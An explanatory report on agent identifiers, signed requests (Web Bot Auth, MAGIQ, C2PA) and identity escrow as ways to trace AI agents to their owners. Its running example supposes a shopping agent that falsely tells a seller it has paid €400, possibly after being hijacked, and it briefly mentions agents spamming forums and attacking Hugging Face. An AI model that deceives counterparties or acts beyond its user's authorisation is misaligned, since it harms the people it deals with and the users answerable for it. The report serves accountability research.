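The lower house never passed the bill. According to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's delay on internet regulation bill fuels far-right hate speech*, its leaders took the bill off the agenda and removed the lawmaker in charge of it in April 2024, after Elon Musk attacked a Supreme Court judge for blocking accounts on X. Latinoamérica21's *Regulation of Digital Platforms in Brazil on the Verge of Succumbing* dates the shelving to June, when the speaker, Arthur Lira, said that talk of censorship had "contaminated" the bill and set up a working group instead. Agência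 Pública's *How Big Tech Killed Brazil's "Fake News Bill"* (2025) blames the bill's failure on lobbying by technology companies.

The bill covered much more than messaging, and the fight that ended it was about censorship and the power of platforms, so its failure is weak evidence of whether Brazilians would accept tracing. In February 2026 a lawmaker introduced a separate bill on government access to data, which applies to messaging services, among others. Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* (2026) lists it as under deliberation.

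### Messages sent by AI agents

India's rule 4(2) doesn't mention AI agents, but the Information Technology Act, on which it is based, defines an originator as a person who sends a message or causes one to be sent. Section 11 also attributes a message to the originator if it came from a system programmed, by them or on their behalf, to operate automatically. If Maria's agent started a rumour in India, Maria would probably count as the originator under this wording. Parliament passed the Act in 2000, with much simpler systems in mind, and it doesn't settle who the originator is if a stranger hijacked the agent. Rule 4(2) also applies only to messaging services, so it wouldn't require the agent's provider to identify the session that produced the message.

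The Russian law at issue in *Podchasov* doesn't mention agents either. It covers electronic communications that "Internet users" send or receive, so a service would have to store an agent's messages along with everyone else's, with nothing to mark them as an agent's.

Brazil's Senate came closest to addressing the question. Its bill would have required services to ban automated accounts that didn't identify themselves as such, but the article on tracing referred only to users. Another bill, from February 2026, would require labels on AI-generated content, including on messaging services, according to Digital Policy Alert. Tom would learn from such a label that a machine wrote the message about the €400, but not whose machine it was.

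## What would an identifier for an AI agent contain?

If Tom knows only that a machine wrote to him, he still has nobody to hold responsible. An agent identifier would let the marketplace determine which machine it was. Chan and colleagues set out a framework for such identifiers in 2024. They compare an identifier to the tail number on a Boeing 747, which refers to that particular plane. An inspector can use the number to look up the plane's maintenance history, along with facts that apply to every 747.

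In their framework, an agent identifier has two parts. One is a unique string that refers to a single instance. In the simplest version, the string joins a code for the system to a code for the session. The other part is a set of attributes, which can be any information that might help someone decide how to deal with the instance. For Maria's camera session, the whole thing might look like this (the details are invented):

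| Part | Example | Who might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Unique string | shopper-4:7f3a91 | Anyone who needs to refer to this session |
| System card | The developer's tests of the shopping agent | A marketplace deciding whether to deal with it |
| Incident record | Earlier complaints about the same system | The marketplace or an investigator |
| Related instances | Strings for the instance that created this one and for any it created | An investigator |
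| User's identity | Maria's name | Government authorities |

Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that providers start with the first four. They think a user's identity may belong in the identifier only when the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent works on critical infrastructure. The stakes are low when an agent buys a used camera, so the marketplace would probably see an identifier without the user's name and have to ask the provider whose session it was.

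The agent would present its identifier to whoever it deals with, including other agents. Auditors and regulators could later get it from those parties or from stored records. Not everyone should see every attribute. The instructions in Maria's session might show that somebody had tampered with the agent, but they also include the most she would pay. The provider could show different attributes to different parties, but it couldn't stop them from passing on what they saw.

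The framework doesn't specify how long an identifier should stay available after the session ends. Chan and colleagues note that storage costs matter and that banks already have to keep records for fixed periods. In Tom's case, the identifier would have to stay available at least until he noticed that the money hadn't arrived.

### Why existing labels aren't enough

User accounts, API tokens and system cards don't identify a particular session, which is a problem when an agent works across several services. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that collects recommendations for its user from search engines, shops and discussion forums, then malfunctions and floods the forums with spam. One forum can cancel the agent's API token and block its network address, but the agent can continue elsewhere. The agent uses a different token on each service, so it isn't obvious that the complaints concern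 the same agent. If it used the same identifier everywhere, the provider could tell that the reports were about one instance and shut it down.

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a more basic weakness of tokens. Many work for whoever presents them, like cash, and people often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs, where others can find them. Many users also give an agent their own password. If Maria did this, the marketplace's records would show that Maria wrote to Tom, and nothing would distinguish her from her agent. The shared login in the Hugging Face case made OpenAI's test runs similarly hard to tell apart. NIST concludes that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of whoever operates them.

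### Three ways to falsify an identifier

An easily faked identifier could do more harm than good. An attacker could send spam in someone else's name, and the innocent user might not have the money or expertise to expose the flaw. Chan and colleagues describe three such attacks and suggest an existing technology to counter each.

When the provider sends the marketplace the identifier for Maria's session, someone on the network could change it to another customer's. TLS, the encryption used for connections to secure websites, lets the marketplace detect any change made in transit.

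An attacker could forge an identifier and claim that the provider issued it. To prevent this, the provider can digitally sign every identifier it issues. The marketplace also has to know that the public key it uses to check the signature belongs to the provider. A trusted third party could vouch for the key, as certificate authorities do for websites.

*Using a genuine identifier for another instance.* An attacker copies the identifier from Maria's session and attaches it to a message from a different agent. The provider's signature on the identifier is still valid, so signing the identifier alone doesn't help. The defence is to bind the identifier to the particular output. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for recording where pictures and other media came from. In simplified form, the provider signs the identifier together with a hash of the message:

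signature = Sign(private key, identifier ‖ H(message))

If the attacker attaches this signature to a different message, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

Chan and colleagues offer these defences as illustrations and didn't build or test them. They acknowledge that an identifier can pass every check and still contain false information. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. The marketplace also has to trust the provider that wrote the identifier.

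The defences would also not reveal a hijacking, because a hijacked agent's lie would still carry the genuine identifier of Maria's session. Chan and colleagues sensibly say that investigators should not rely on identifiers alone or treat them as conclusive.

### Linking an agent to those it creates

An agent can start other agents, each with its own identifier. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an instance to run a personalised influence campaign. The instance creates many others, and each targets one person. The people targeted might then complain about different agents that seem unrelated. But if each new identifier links to the original instance's identifier, a single complaint can lead investigators to the source of the campaign.

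In a second example, an agent creates several others, possibly through different providers, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each caller's identifier with its record of the call. When victims complain, the company tells the police, who ask the providers for their logs, with a warrant if necessary. The links then lead the police to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues don't claim that this would solve otherwise impossible cases. The police might be able to trace the calls through internet addresses instead, so on a cautious estimate the identifiers would only save time.

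Providers would need rules about when to issue a new identifier. A new chat would get one, but a reloaded session would keep its old one because earlier incidents may help explain what the agent does next. If a user asks for a second answer and then continues both versions of the conversation, each version would get its own identifier, with a link to their common ancestor. A customer who trains a modified version of a model would get a new system code linked to the original model's.

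The links would be incomplete, because a provider can't detect every new instance and users could probably avoid some links. Chan and colleagues say a provider could find more links by comparing what a user typed into different sessions, but this would make those sessions less confidential. They consider it invasive and perhaps appropriate only in high-stakes areas.

Parent and child links also don't show which agents worked together. In the Hugging Face case, an agent that called itself PHASEONE handed its notes to another agent. Neither appears to have created the other, so these links would probably not have connected them.

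### What happens to agents without identifiers?

Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments in areas where agents can have a large impact, such as financial transactions or contact with people. They think services should still admit agents without identifiers, but could limit how quickly those agents act. For example, a marketplace might let an unidentified agent write to five sellers an hour, which would be enough to buy a camera but too few for a mass scam.

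Governments could apply stronger pressure by requiring banks to ask for an identifier before an agent makes a large transfer. Software could also do so by warning people about unidentified agents. Chan and colleagues point out that secure connections became normal on the web without a central authority enforcing them, partly because browsers warned users about sites that lacked them.

People who run a model on their own hardware have no provider to issue an identifier. If services required one, these people would lose access or have to switch to a provider. Chan and colleagues suggest learning from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that automatically issues security certificates to websites. They leave the practical details to later work.

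A Let's Encrypt certificate shows that someone controls a web address, but not who they are. If identifiers for agents were as easy to get, self-run models wouldn't be shut out, but Tom might have an identifier with no accountable person behind it. Checking each owner's identity would fix that but make identifiers harder to get.

### Drafts, standards work and early products

Standards bodies have taken up the subject, but much of their work is at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, described a possible NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. They asked what information an agent's identity needs and whether it should be permanent or last only for a task. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026)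 in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a talk on 10 November. Galluzzo still describes the project as "planned".

The project would begin with agents that companies use internally, and Booth and colleagues exclude outside agents from untrusted sources for now. Tom's problem is with that kind of agent. NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are harder because a business has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

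Proposals differ on how long an identifier should last. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as a signature of its current code and model. Services would recheck the identity before every critical operation, so an altered agent would fail the check.

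*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes a permanent identifier instead. The draft describes several layers of labels for AGTP, a proposed protocol for agents' requests. An Agent-ID is a hash of the document that records the agent's creation, and it stays the same for the agent's working life. An Owner-ID leads to a document with the legal identity of the person or organisation accountable for the agent. Other labels identify each session, task, request and action, and the decision that authorised the action.

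After each action, the system hashes the signed record to produce an Audit-ID. The record includes the previous Audit-ID, which joins the records into a chain:

Audit-ID(n) = H(record n, including Audit-ID(n − 1))

Suppose the record of the false message to Tom is number 40. If someone later changes it, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 41. If someone deletes it, record 41 refers to a missing record. Hood would treat such a break as evidence of forgery or omission. The chain makes it hard to change the history unnoticed, but it can't show that a record was true when the system made it.

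This design is much stricter than that of Chan and colleagues. It requires the agent to send its own label and its owner's with every request, even a request to view a product page. Systems that use the protocol would have to refuse an agent whose identifier they couldn't look up. An agent without a traceable owner would rank as merely experimental, however trustworthy it seemed otherwise.

Hood's proposal has no official standing. Anyone can submit an internet draft to the IETF, which has not adopted or endorsed this one. The June version was due to expire on 3 December 2026. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an individual submission from May, also has no official standing. It proposes an audit trail that would let investigators reconstruct every step from what a user wanted to what the agent did, including any handovers between agents.

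The IETF has been slow to agree on what to standardise. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an exploratory session on tracing agents that act for users across several services. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Forkast reported that participants at the IETF's 126th meeting voted 154 to 51 to form a working group on communication between agents, but rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38.

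*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that an AUDIT session did take place at the next meeting, in San Francisco. Participants at another session there discussed OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act on someone's account without their password. OAuth gives each program a client identifier, but its users have not always been clear about whether this refers to a piece of software or to one running copy. An identifier for the software would tell Tom which shopping agent he dealt with, but that agent has thousands of users, so he would need an identifier for the running copy to single out the session that lied to him.

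The Credentials Community Group is a discussion group on digital credentials hosted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. At the meeting recorded in the group's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* minutes (2026), the company Vouched demonstrated MCPI, its proposed framework for agent identity and delegation. Presenting a proposal to the group doesn't make it a W3C standard. The group also discussed its mailing list's ban on non-human agents, which was meant to ensure that every message came from an identifiable person.

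Some products already exist. Cisco has announced the first release of AGNTCY Agent Identity, which assigns credentials to agents and checks them, though an announcement doesn't show how widely it is used. NIST says that many vendors are building registries and credentials for agents. Other developers are working on signatures for agents' web requests, including a scheme called Web Bot Auth. But PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged in August that there is no common system even within the US government.

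### A record of everything an agent does

An identifier that helps Tom find one lie could also help a company track Maria across the internet. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. Services could record the identifiers they encounter and build a profile of each user's preferences. Advertisers could then try to influence what a person's agent buys, and political groups could try to influence how that person votes.

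Using an agent may reveal more about a person than ordinary browsing does. Flanagan contrasts someone who visits several airline websites with someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of those details, but shared identifiers might let someone combine them.

Giving each session its own identifier offers some privacy protection. If Maria's camera session and her holiday session have different strings, a company can't match them by the strings alone. This helps less with an assistant that runs for months, and links between parent and child instances may reconnect separate sessions. An unchanging owner label, as in Hood's draft, removes almost all of this protection, because anyone who can compare records from two services can match the label.

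Flanagan also points out that a service can check whether an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave it. Some proposed registries therefore keep the principal's name hidden. But Chan and colleagues note that even without a name in the identifier, the times and details in an incident report could be enough to identify the user. Certificates of good behaviour raise another problem, because an auditor might have to read an agent's whole history to certify that nobody has hijacked it.

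### Registries that leak or grow

Somebody has to hold the records that connect an identifier to a user. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal such a database and that an overreaching government could demand it. The database itself adds little new information, because providers already know which account started each session. But the identifiers would also appear in the logs of shops, clinics and banks, so a thief with the provider's database could identify the users in all of those logs. Deleting the records sooner would reduce the damage but leave less time to investigate a complaint.

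Critics may also doubt that identifiers would stay confined to high-stakes uses. Chan and colleagues want to start there, but they expect pressure to attach more information once identifiers exist. For example, a service that linked certain patterns of activity to abuse would have a reason to collect data on those patterns from everyone. The proposed starting point is already broad, because "contacting humans" includes online messaging. A rule written for scam calls could therefore cover most messages that agents send to people, including the one from Maria's agent to Tom.

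Formal limits on where services may require identifiers would help, but commercial pressure could make identifiers widespread anyway. Chan and colleagues foresee agents that prefer to deal only with other agents that have identifiers. Maria might then have to accept the loss of privacy, because an agent without an identifier could no longer get much done.

### Who would be left out, and who would stay out?

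Requiring identifiers could exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Flanagan mentions people who need help using websites because of a disability. If such a person ran their own agent and a service refused it, they might lose access altogether. Even people with identifiers could be treated unfairly if services used the attached information to rank them. Chan and colleagues compare this to automated filters for abusive language that are biased against African American English. A fraud score could also disadvantage people who resemble past offenders.

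Chan and colleagues suggest limiting the speed of unidentified agents, which is better than refusing them. The agents' owners would still get worse service, though, and a limit that is harmless for a shopper could seriously harm a small business that runs its own model.

A scammer has an incentive not to register. Chan and colleagues accept that identifiers can't prevent all misuse, but say services can require them for access. The telephone company in their example could refuse to connect an unidentified agent. This works only if the service can recognise an agent, which NIST says is difficult when the agent uses a person's login. Requiring identifiers would also do little against agents that break in rather than request access, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

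The objection is weaker when the user planned no harm. If Maria only wanted a camera and her agent invented the payment on its own, she would have had no reason to avoid identifiers, and her provider could have attached one automatically. The same is true if a stranger hijacked her agent. Identifiers therefore seem most useful for accidents and hijackings involving ordinary commercial agents, and least useful against criminals who choose their own tools.

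## What does a digital signature on an agent's request prove?

If Maria's provider attaches an identifier to her shopping agent, the marketplace needs a way to check that the identifier is genuine. Any program can copy the name an agent gives in its requests, so many sites also check the internet address a request came from. The address is unreliable too, because cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers and reassign them over time.

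The Web Bot Auth protocol uses digital signatures instead. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, after OpenAI had started signing requests from Operator, its browsing agent. The protocol builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing web requests, and adds rules about which parts of a request a bot must sign and where a site can find the bot's public key.

### One signed request

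Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version. Before the agent sends anything, its operator (here, Maria's provider) creates a private key and publishes the matching public key in a file on its own website. Suppose Maria's agent then contacts the marketplace at 14:02. It sends these details with its request (the values are invented and simplified):

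| Field | Example | What it tells the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Site | market.example | Which website the request is for |
| Signature-Agent | shopper.example | Where to find the operator's public keys |
| Covered parts | Site, Signature-Agent | Which parts of the request the agent signed |
| Created | 14:02:00 | When the agent made the signature |
| Expires | 14:03:00 | When to stop accepting it |
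| Key ID | ba3e64 | Which of the operator's keys to use |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | What the signature is for |
| Signature | A long string | The result of the calculation below |

Leaving out some formatting, the agent's software computes

signature = Sign(private key, site ‖ Signature-Agent ‖ covered parts ‖ created ‖ expires ‖ key ID ‖ tag)

The marketplace fetches the operator's key file over a secure connection, finds the key that matches the key ID, and checks the signature and the time. If anyone has changed one of the signed values, the check fails. The marketplace keeps a copy of the key file so it doesn't have to fetch it for every request. It can do this on its own server or leave it to a company such as Cloudflare, whose network receives the request first.

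When the marketplace can't fetch the key file, Meunier and Major call the request "unverified" rather than "invalid", because an outage on the operator's website doesn't mean the request was forged.

The identifier in this system is the web address of the key file, so the key itself can change. An operator can publish a new key next to the old one and later remove the old one, and sites will still recognise its agents.

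### What the signature leaves out

A valid signature proves that someone who held one of the operator's published keys signed the listed parts of the request. In Tom's case, the minimum signature above covers only the site and the key address. The sentence "I have paid the €400" is in the body of the request, which that signature doesn't cover. The signature also doesn't show whether the agent was reading a page or posting a message.

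An agent can extend its signature to the body of a request by including a hash of the body in the signed parts. Meunier and Major made this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and a required hash would force agents to hold back data they could otherwise stream. Without the hash, the marketplace can still show from its own logs that the false message arrived with a valid signature, but the signature alone wouldn't convince a court that the operator's software had signed those words.

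Even a signature over the whole message would identify only the operator. All the operator's customers may share one key, so the signature doesn't show which session the message to Tom came from, whether Maria was the customer, or whether she had authorised it. This limit is deliberate, because the charter of the working group developing the standard, reproduced on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, rules out authenticating the person behind an agent. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares the result to knowing who is knocking without knowing whether to open the door.

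A request can carry several signatures. Meunier and Major give the example of Alice, whose agent uses a browser that another company runs. The agent signs the request, and the browser then signs both the request and the agent's signature. A site can verify that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but it can't verify that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

Websites want to know more than which operator sent a request. Cloudflare's November post *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes servers that can see an intermediary but not the user behind it. If one customer of a shopping agent harasses sellers, a marketplace that knows only the operator has to tolerate the harassment or block all of the agent's customers. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites can now use a "Hashed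 User ID" to act against one account behind a shared agent.

A label of this kind would help the marketplace stop one abusive customer without learning their name. But if different sites received the same label, they could use it to track the customer, as with any shared identifier. Tying a signing key to a particular person creates a related risk. An early version of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) prohibited operators from doing this. The current version no longer prohibits the practice, but explains that such a key could be used for tracking.

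### Replayed requests, stolen keys and unsigned traffic

Someone who observes a signed request can reuse its signature on the same site until it expires. If the signature covers only the site, it will also pass the check on a different request to that site. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Rijo explains in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026) that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether it has seen a signature before. A site can ask for a one-time number in each signature, but its servers then need a shared record of used numbers to notice a repeat.

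Secure connections hide the signatures from most outsiders, but the companies that handle traffic on a site's behalf see them. Meunier and Major warn that such a company could impersonate an agent by replaying its signatures to other companies serving the same site.

A stolen key is more serious because the thief can sign new requests. The protocol gives the operator no way to tell sites that a key is no longer valid. The operator can only remove it from the key file and wait for sites to fetch the file again. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, sites may keep their copy for a day, so a key removed at noon could still work until noon the next day. Any harm the thief did in that time would appear to come from the operator.

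A careless check can also lead a site to blame the wrong operator. If the marketplace looks up keys by key ID alone, it may accept a signature from one operator's key and attribute the request to another operator named in the Signature-Agent field. The second operator can't detect this, because nobody fetches its key file. The current rules therefore require sites to look up the key and the address together.

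At a meeting in Montréal, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025), Jonathan Hoyland raised the related problem that anyone can put someone else's public key on their own website. The current rules require the signature to cover the key address, so an impostor can't change that address on a genuine request without invalidating the signature. Meunier and Major also recommend, but don't require, that operators sign the key file to prove they hold the private keys.

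Signing is voluntary, so none of this affects an agent that doesn't sign. An operator with a bad reputation can also start again under a new web address. Meunier and Major say they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. They warn sites against drawing conclusions from a missing signature, because most web requests don't have one. An unsigned request may come from a person, a criminal's agent or a library's old archiving program.

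### A late standard already in use

The IETF formed its Web Bot Auth working group on 23 October 2025. *WG Action* (2025), the IETF's announcement, set deadlines of April 2026 for two technical standards and August 2026 for a guide to good practice. The group delivered none of them on time. In Montréal, several participants objected to the proposed documents and asked the group to define the problem first. One of them thought it would cost less to have both sides present certificates when they connect.

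The group didn't adopt the signature protocol as its own document until 1 September 2026. It is still a draft and expires in March 2027 unless someone updates it. The group has also discussed a rival approach, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), which is designed to let a site limit bots without tying a request to a particular sender.

Companies didn't wait for the standard. Rijo's explainer describes several that sign or check requests:

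- *Cloudflare* checks signatures across its whole network.
- *OpenAI* signs requests from its ChatGPT agent.
- *Google* signs some of its agent's requests but calls this experimental, and advises sites to keep relying mainly on internet addresses.
- *Amazon* signs the browser traffic of agents on its Bedrock AgentCore service with a key that belongs to the service. It plans to add separate keys for individual customers.
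- *Visa and Mastercard* worked with Cloudflare on payment systems for shopping agents that use the same kind of signature.

Meta started later, signing some of its Muse agent's requests from around 12 October without announcing it, according to findings by the bot-detection firm DataDome reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). DataDome also found that few of the agent's requests were signed by the end of the month. Meta and OpenAI account for most agent requests, so the signed share could rise greatly if Meta alone signed more of its requests.

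### Signing the messages between agents

Web Bot Auth covers only websites meant for people. If Tom also had an agent, and the two agents negotiated directly, their messages would fall outside the working group's charter. *MAGIQ* (Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this situation, meant to link every message to the agent that sent it and to that agent's user. The paper gives the example of a malicious agent that asks an honest one to do a small piece of work, which turns out to be part of a cyberattack. The honest agent's owner would want to prove where the request came from.

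In MAGIQ, a central registry checks each user's real identity, and users sign the keys of their own agents. Before two agents talk, the one that starts the conversation asks the registry for permission and for the other agent's details. Each user also limits how many messages their agent may send.

A hash chain enforces the limit. Suppose Maria allows ten messages. Her agent picks a secret starting value s₀ and computes

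sᵢ = H(sᵢ₋₁, i, session, recipient)

for i from 1 to 10. Maria's software signs the last value, s₁₀. With its first message, the agent reveals s₉, and Tom's agent checks that hashing it gives s₁₀. The second message reveals s₈, and so on. Nobody can work out an earlier value from a later one, so Tom's agent can't invent the next value, and after ten messages Maria's agent has none left. Because the session and the recipient are part of each hash, the agent can't use the same chain in another conversation.

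The opening message also carries the agent's digital signature. Later messages carry a tag computed with a secret key that both agents share, which is much faster. Avizeh and colleagues say that anyone can verify who sent each message, but this is hard to reconcile with a shared key, since either agent could have computed the tag. Meunier and Major prohibit shared keys in Web Bot Auth because a signer could then deny a signature. MAGIQ's evidence may therefore convince Tom's agent more easily than a court would be convinced.

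The security proof also makes the strong assumptions that users are trustworthy and that the registry follows the rules, although the cyberattack example involves a malicious user. The registry can also learn who contacts whom. Avizeh and colleagues try to limit what it learns but don't analyse how much it can still learn.

MAGIQ is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, which could break the signatures in common use today. This makes setup slow. Registering each user or agent takes about 36 seconds of computing on the user's side, but happens only once. After that, each step in opening a session takes less than 5 milliseconds, and each message adds 0.03 milliseconds of computing for each agent.

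Avizeh and colleagues also estimated the delay for whole tasks, with one agent in Europe, the other in Asia and the registry in the western United States. MAGIQ added 0.176 seconds to a task, compared with 0.165 for SAGA, an older system without protection against quantum computers. Most of the delay came from contacting the registry. The AI models took between 7 and 36 seconds per task, so users would hardly notice the difference. These results come from a prototype and don't show how a registry would perform with millions of agents.

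### Signing pictures and other files

An agent can also mislead someone with a file. Suppose Maria's agent had sent Tom a picture of a bank receipt. C2PA, the standard for recording where media came from, might have shown him that an AI image generator made it.

A camera or program that supports C2PA signs a record called a manifest and attaches it to each file. The manifest contains a hash of the file's contents and statements about how the file was made, such as which device took a photograph or which program edited it. If someone later changes the file without adding a new signed record, the hash no longer matches, but the statements could still be false even if the hash matches.

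In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera could produce a valid signature for a picture it hadn't taken. The signature on the false picture was mathematically valid, so checking it more carefully wouldn't have exposed the problem. Nikon suspended its authentication service in September and revoked the certificates it had issued. These certificates authenticated the cameras' keys, so revoking them also removed support for the signatures on genuine photographs.

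Many websites and apps also remove a picture's manifest when they compress or convert the file, usually not to hide anything. A picture without a manifest may therefore be a genuine photograph that someone sent through a chat app.

### Signed telephone calls

Signatures have been tested for longer on the US telephone network, where the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required large carriers to sign calls on the internet-based parts of their networks since June 2021. Under this system, called STIR/SHAKEN, the carrier where a call starts signs the caller's number and adds a grade. An A means the carrier knows the customer and knows that they are allowed to use the number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network.

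In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The calls displayed the number of a local political organiser who had nothing to do with them. The carrier Lingo Telecom had signed them with an A-level attestation, which asserts that the caller is entitled to use the number displayed. Lingo later paid $1 million to settle the FCC's case and agreed to check its customers more carefully.

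Investigators traced the calls through the carriers' records. A telephone industry group starts with the carrier that delivered a suspicious call, asks which company passed it on, and repeats the question until it reaches the source. The FCC requires carriers to answer within 24 hours. Sixteen days after the calls, New Hampshire's attorney general publicly named Lingo and the company he believed was the source. The investigation led to Steve Kramer, a political consultant, who admitted arranging the calls. The FCC fined him $6 million, but in 2025 a jury acquitted him of state criminal charges.

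The signature misstated the caller's right to the number, but a signature does identify the carrier that made it. Many calls also lose their signature when they pass through older equipment that can't carry it. Those calls can still be traced through each carrier's records, without anyone having recorded what the caller said. However, carriers are easier to question than the operators of AI agents because they are registered companies with a legal duty to answer.

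### Who decides whose signature counts?

Critics of Web Bot Auth worry about the companies that check signatures. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, approves of signing requests but objects to how Cloudflare uses the signatures. To get onto Cloudflare's list of recognised bots and agents, an operator had to apply, meet the company's policies and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removed operators whose traffic fell to little or nothing. Nemethi accepts that this keeps the list reliable for Cloudflare's customers, but argues that it makes the company a gatekeeper and disadvantages new or specialised agents.

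Cloudflare also has a financial interest in recognising bots, because a site can't charge a bot without knowing whose it is. According to Rijo's explainer, Cloudflare added signatures to its verified bots programme on 1 July 2025, the same day it began testing a system for charging bots to read web pages.

*Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) describes similar disputes within the IETF. Hardly anyone objects to slowing down bots that overload a site. But if sites can choose exactly which bots to admit, every bot may eventually need to authenticate itself, which would make it harder for newcomers to compete with established companies. People who rely on agents or accessibility tools could lose access to pages they can read today. Some participants also value bots as a check on powerful websites, though Nottingham points out that some bots are more powerful than the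 sites they visit. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, an article for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble (2026) defends automated access more generally, because people use it to find, preserve and analyse public information.

Cloudflare had already said when it proposed the protocol that site owners can check signatures on their own servers, and that the method is an open standard that doesn't depend on Cloudflare. The current draft supports this, since an operator can publish a key without permission and a site can verify it without having dealt with the operator before. In October 2025 Cloudflare also published a format that others can use to run their own lists of signing agents.

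Signatures could help small operators. Sites currently judge many bots by their internet address, so an operator that rents its servers loses its reputation when the address changes. With a signature, it could switch cloud companies and keep its reputation.

This addresses the worry about who can check a signature better than the one about who decides which signatures to trust. A small shop probably won't investigate thousands of unfamiliar operators, so it will tend to use whatever list its security company supplies. If Maria's agent came from a new company that wasn't on the list, the marketplace might turn it away despite its valid signature. In its charter, the working group promises to consider the openness of the web and to avoid bottlenecks, but it hasn't finished the guide in which it was supposed to do so.

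## Can an agent be accountable while its owner stays anonymous?

A marketplace may admit Maria's agent because it trusts the operator's signature, but Maria may not want every site to learn who she is. Suppose the marketplace lets agents trade without an account in their owner's name. Tom then needs Maria's name only if the €400 doesn't arrive.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) turns Tom's side of this into a principle called traceable identity. For any action, there should be a way to find out which agent took it, who the agent was working for and what it had permission to do. An agent can meet this standard without revealing these details to everyone it deals with.

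The usual compromise is *identity escrow*, in which somebody holds the link between a pseudonym and a real person and reveals it only under agreed conditions. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* traces the term to a 1998 paper by Kilian and Petrank, and the underlying idea to David Chaum, who argued in 1985 that transaction systems could prevent abuse without identifying everyone. A workshop in August 2026 and a Chinese national project have applied escrow to AI agents. Anonymous Bot Authentication, a proposal for websites, does not use escrow, so nobody can use the system to look up an agent's owner afterwards.

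### A number plate for agents

A pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID) ties an agent to a responsible legal person without revealing who that person is. Like a number plate, it means little by itself, but a registry can connect it to an owner. Hadfield and colleagues report that participants at a workshop on 8 and 9 August designed a system around this identifier. The 25 participants came from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry.

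"Pairwise" normally means each service sees a different pseudonym for the same party. The marketplace might know Maria's agent as p-19c4 and a clinic might know it as p-a207, so they couldn't match their records by comparing identifiers. Hadfield and colleagues don't explain how the registry would generate PPIDs or whether they would work exactly this way.

*At registration*, the agent signs up with a third-party registry and names Maria as its principal, so the registry has her identity on record. The registry also stores a profile of the agent that lists its model, the tests that model has been through, the company that provides the agent, what the agent may do and who approved those permissions. The profile can also include Maria's name.

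*In ordinary use*, the marketplace can choose to ignore identity, confirm that the agent has a PPID, or ask the registry for particular parts of the profile if the agent allows it. For a used camera, the marketplace might check only that the agent has a PPID. A bank might ask for the principal's name before it lets an agent transfer a large sum. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to the rules for people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

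*After harm*, Tom or an investigator asks the registry who is behind p-19c4. If a neutral third party holds the name in escrow, it discloses the name only through due process, which Hadfield and colleagues don't define. Requiring a court order would protect Maria from nosy sellers, but getting one could cost Tom more than the camera did. Hadfield and colleagues also write that the other party to a deal could send the registry tracing requests "as necessary", which sounds like a much easier standard to meet.

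This is still a proposal. Hadfield and colleagues argue that companies could build it from existing and proposed standards, without a new law or government body. Registration would then be voluntary at first, and Tom would presumably have to rely on ordinary court powers to make an unwilling registry answer. The design also has to handle agents that people copy, split or merge. Hadfield and colleagues want it to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years, but they don't say how.

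### Two agencies, half the link each

A registry that stores the whole link between an agent and its owner can reveal that link on its own. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a Chinese system that gives each half of the link to a different government body. The paper calls this split-knowledge binding.

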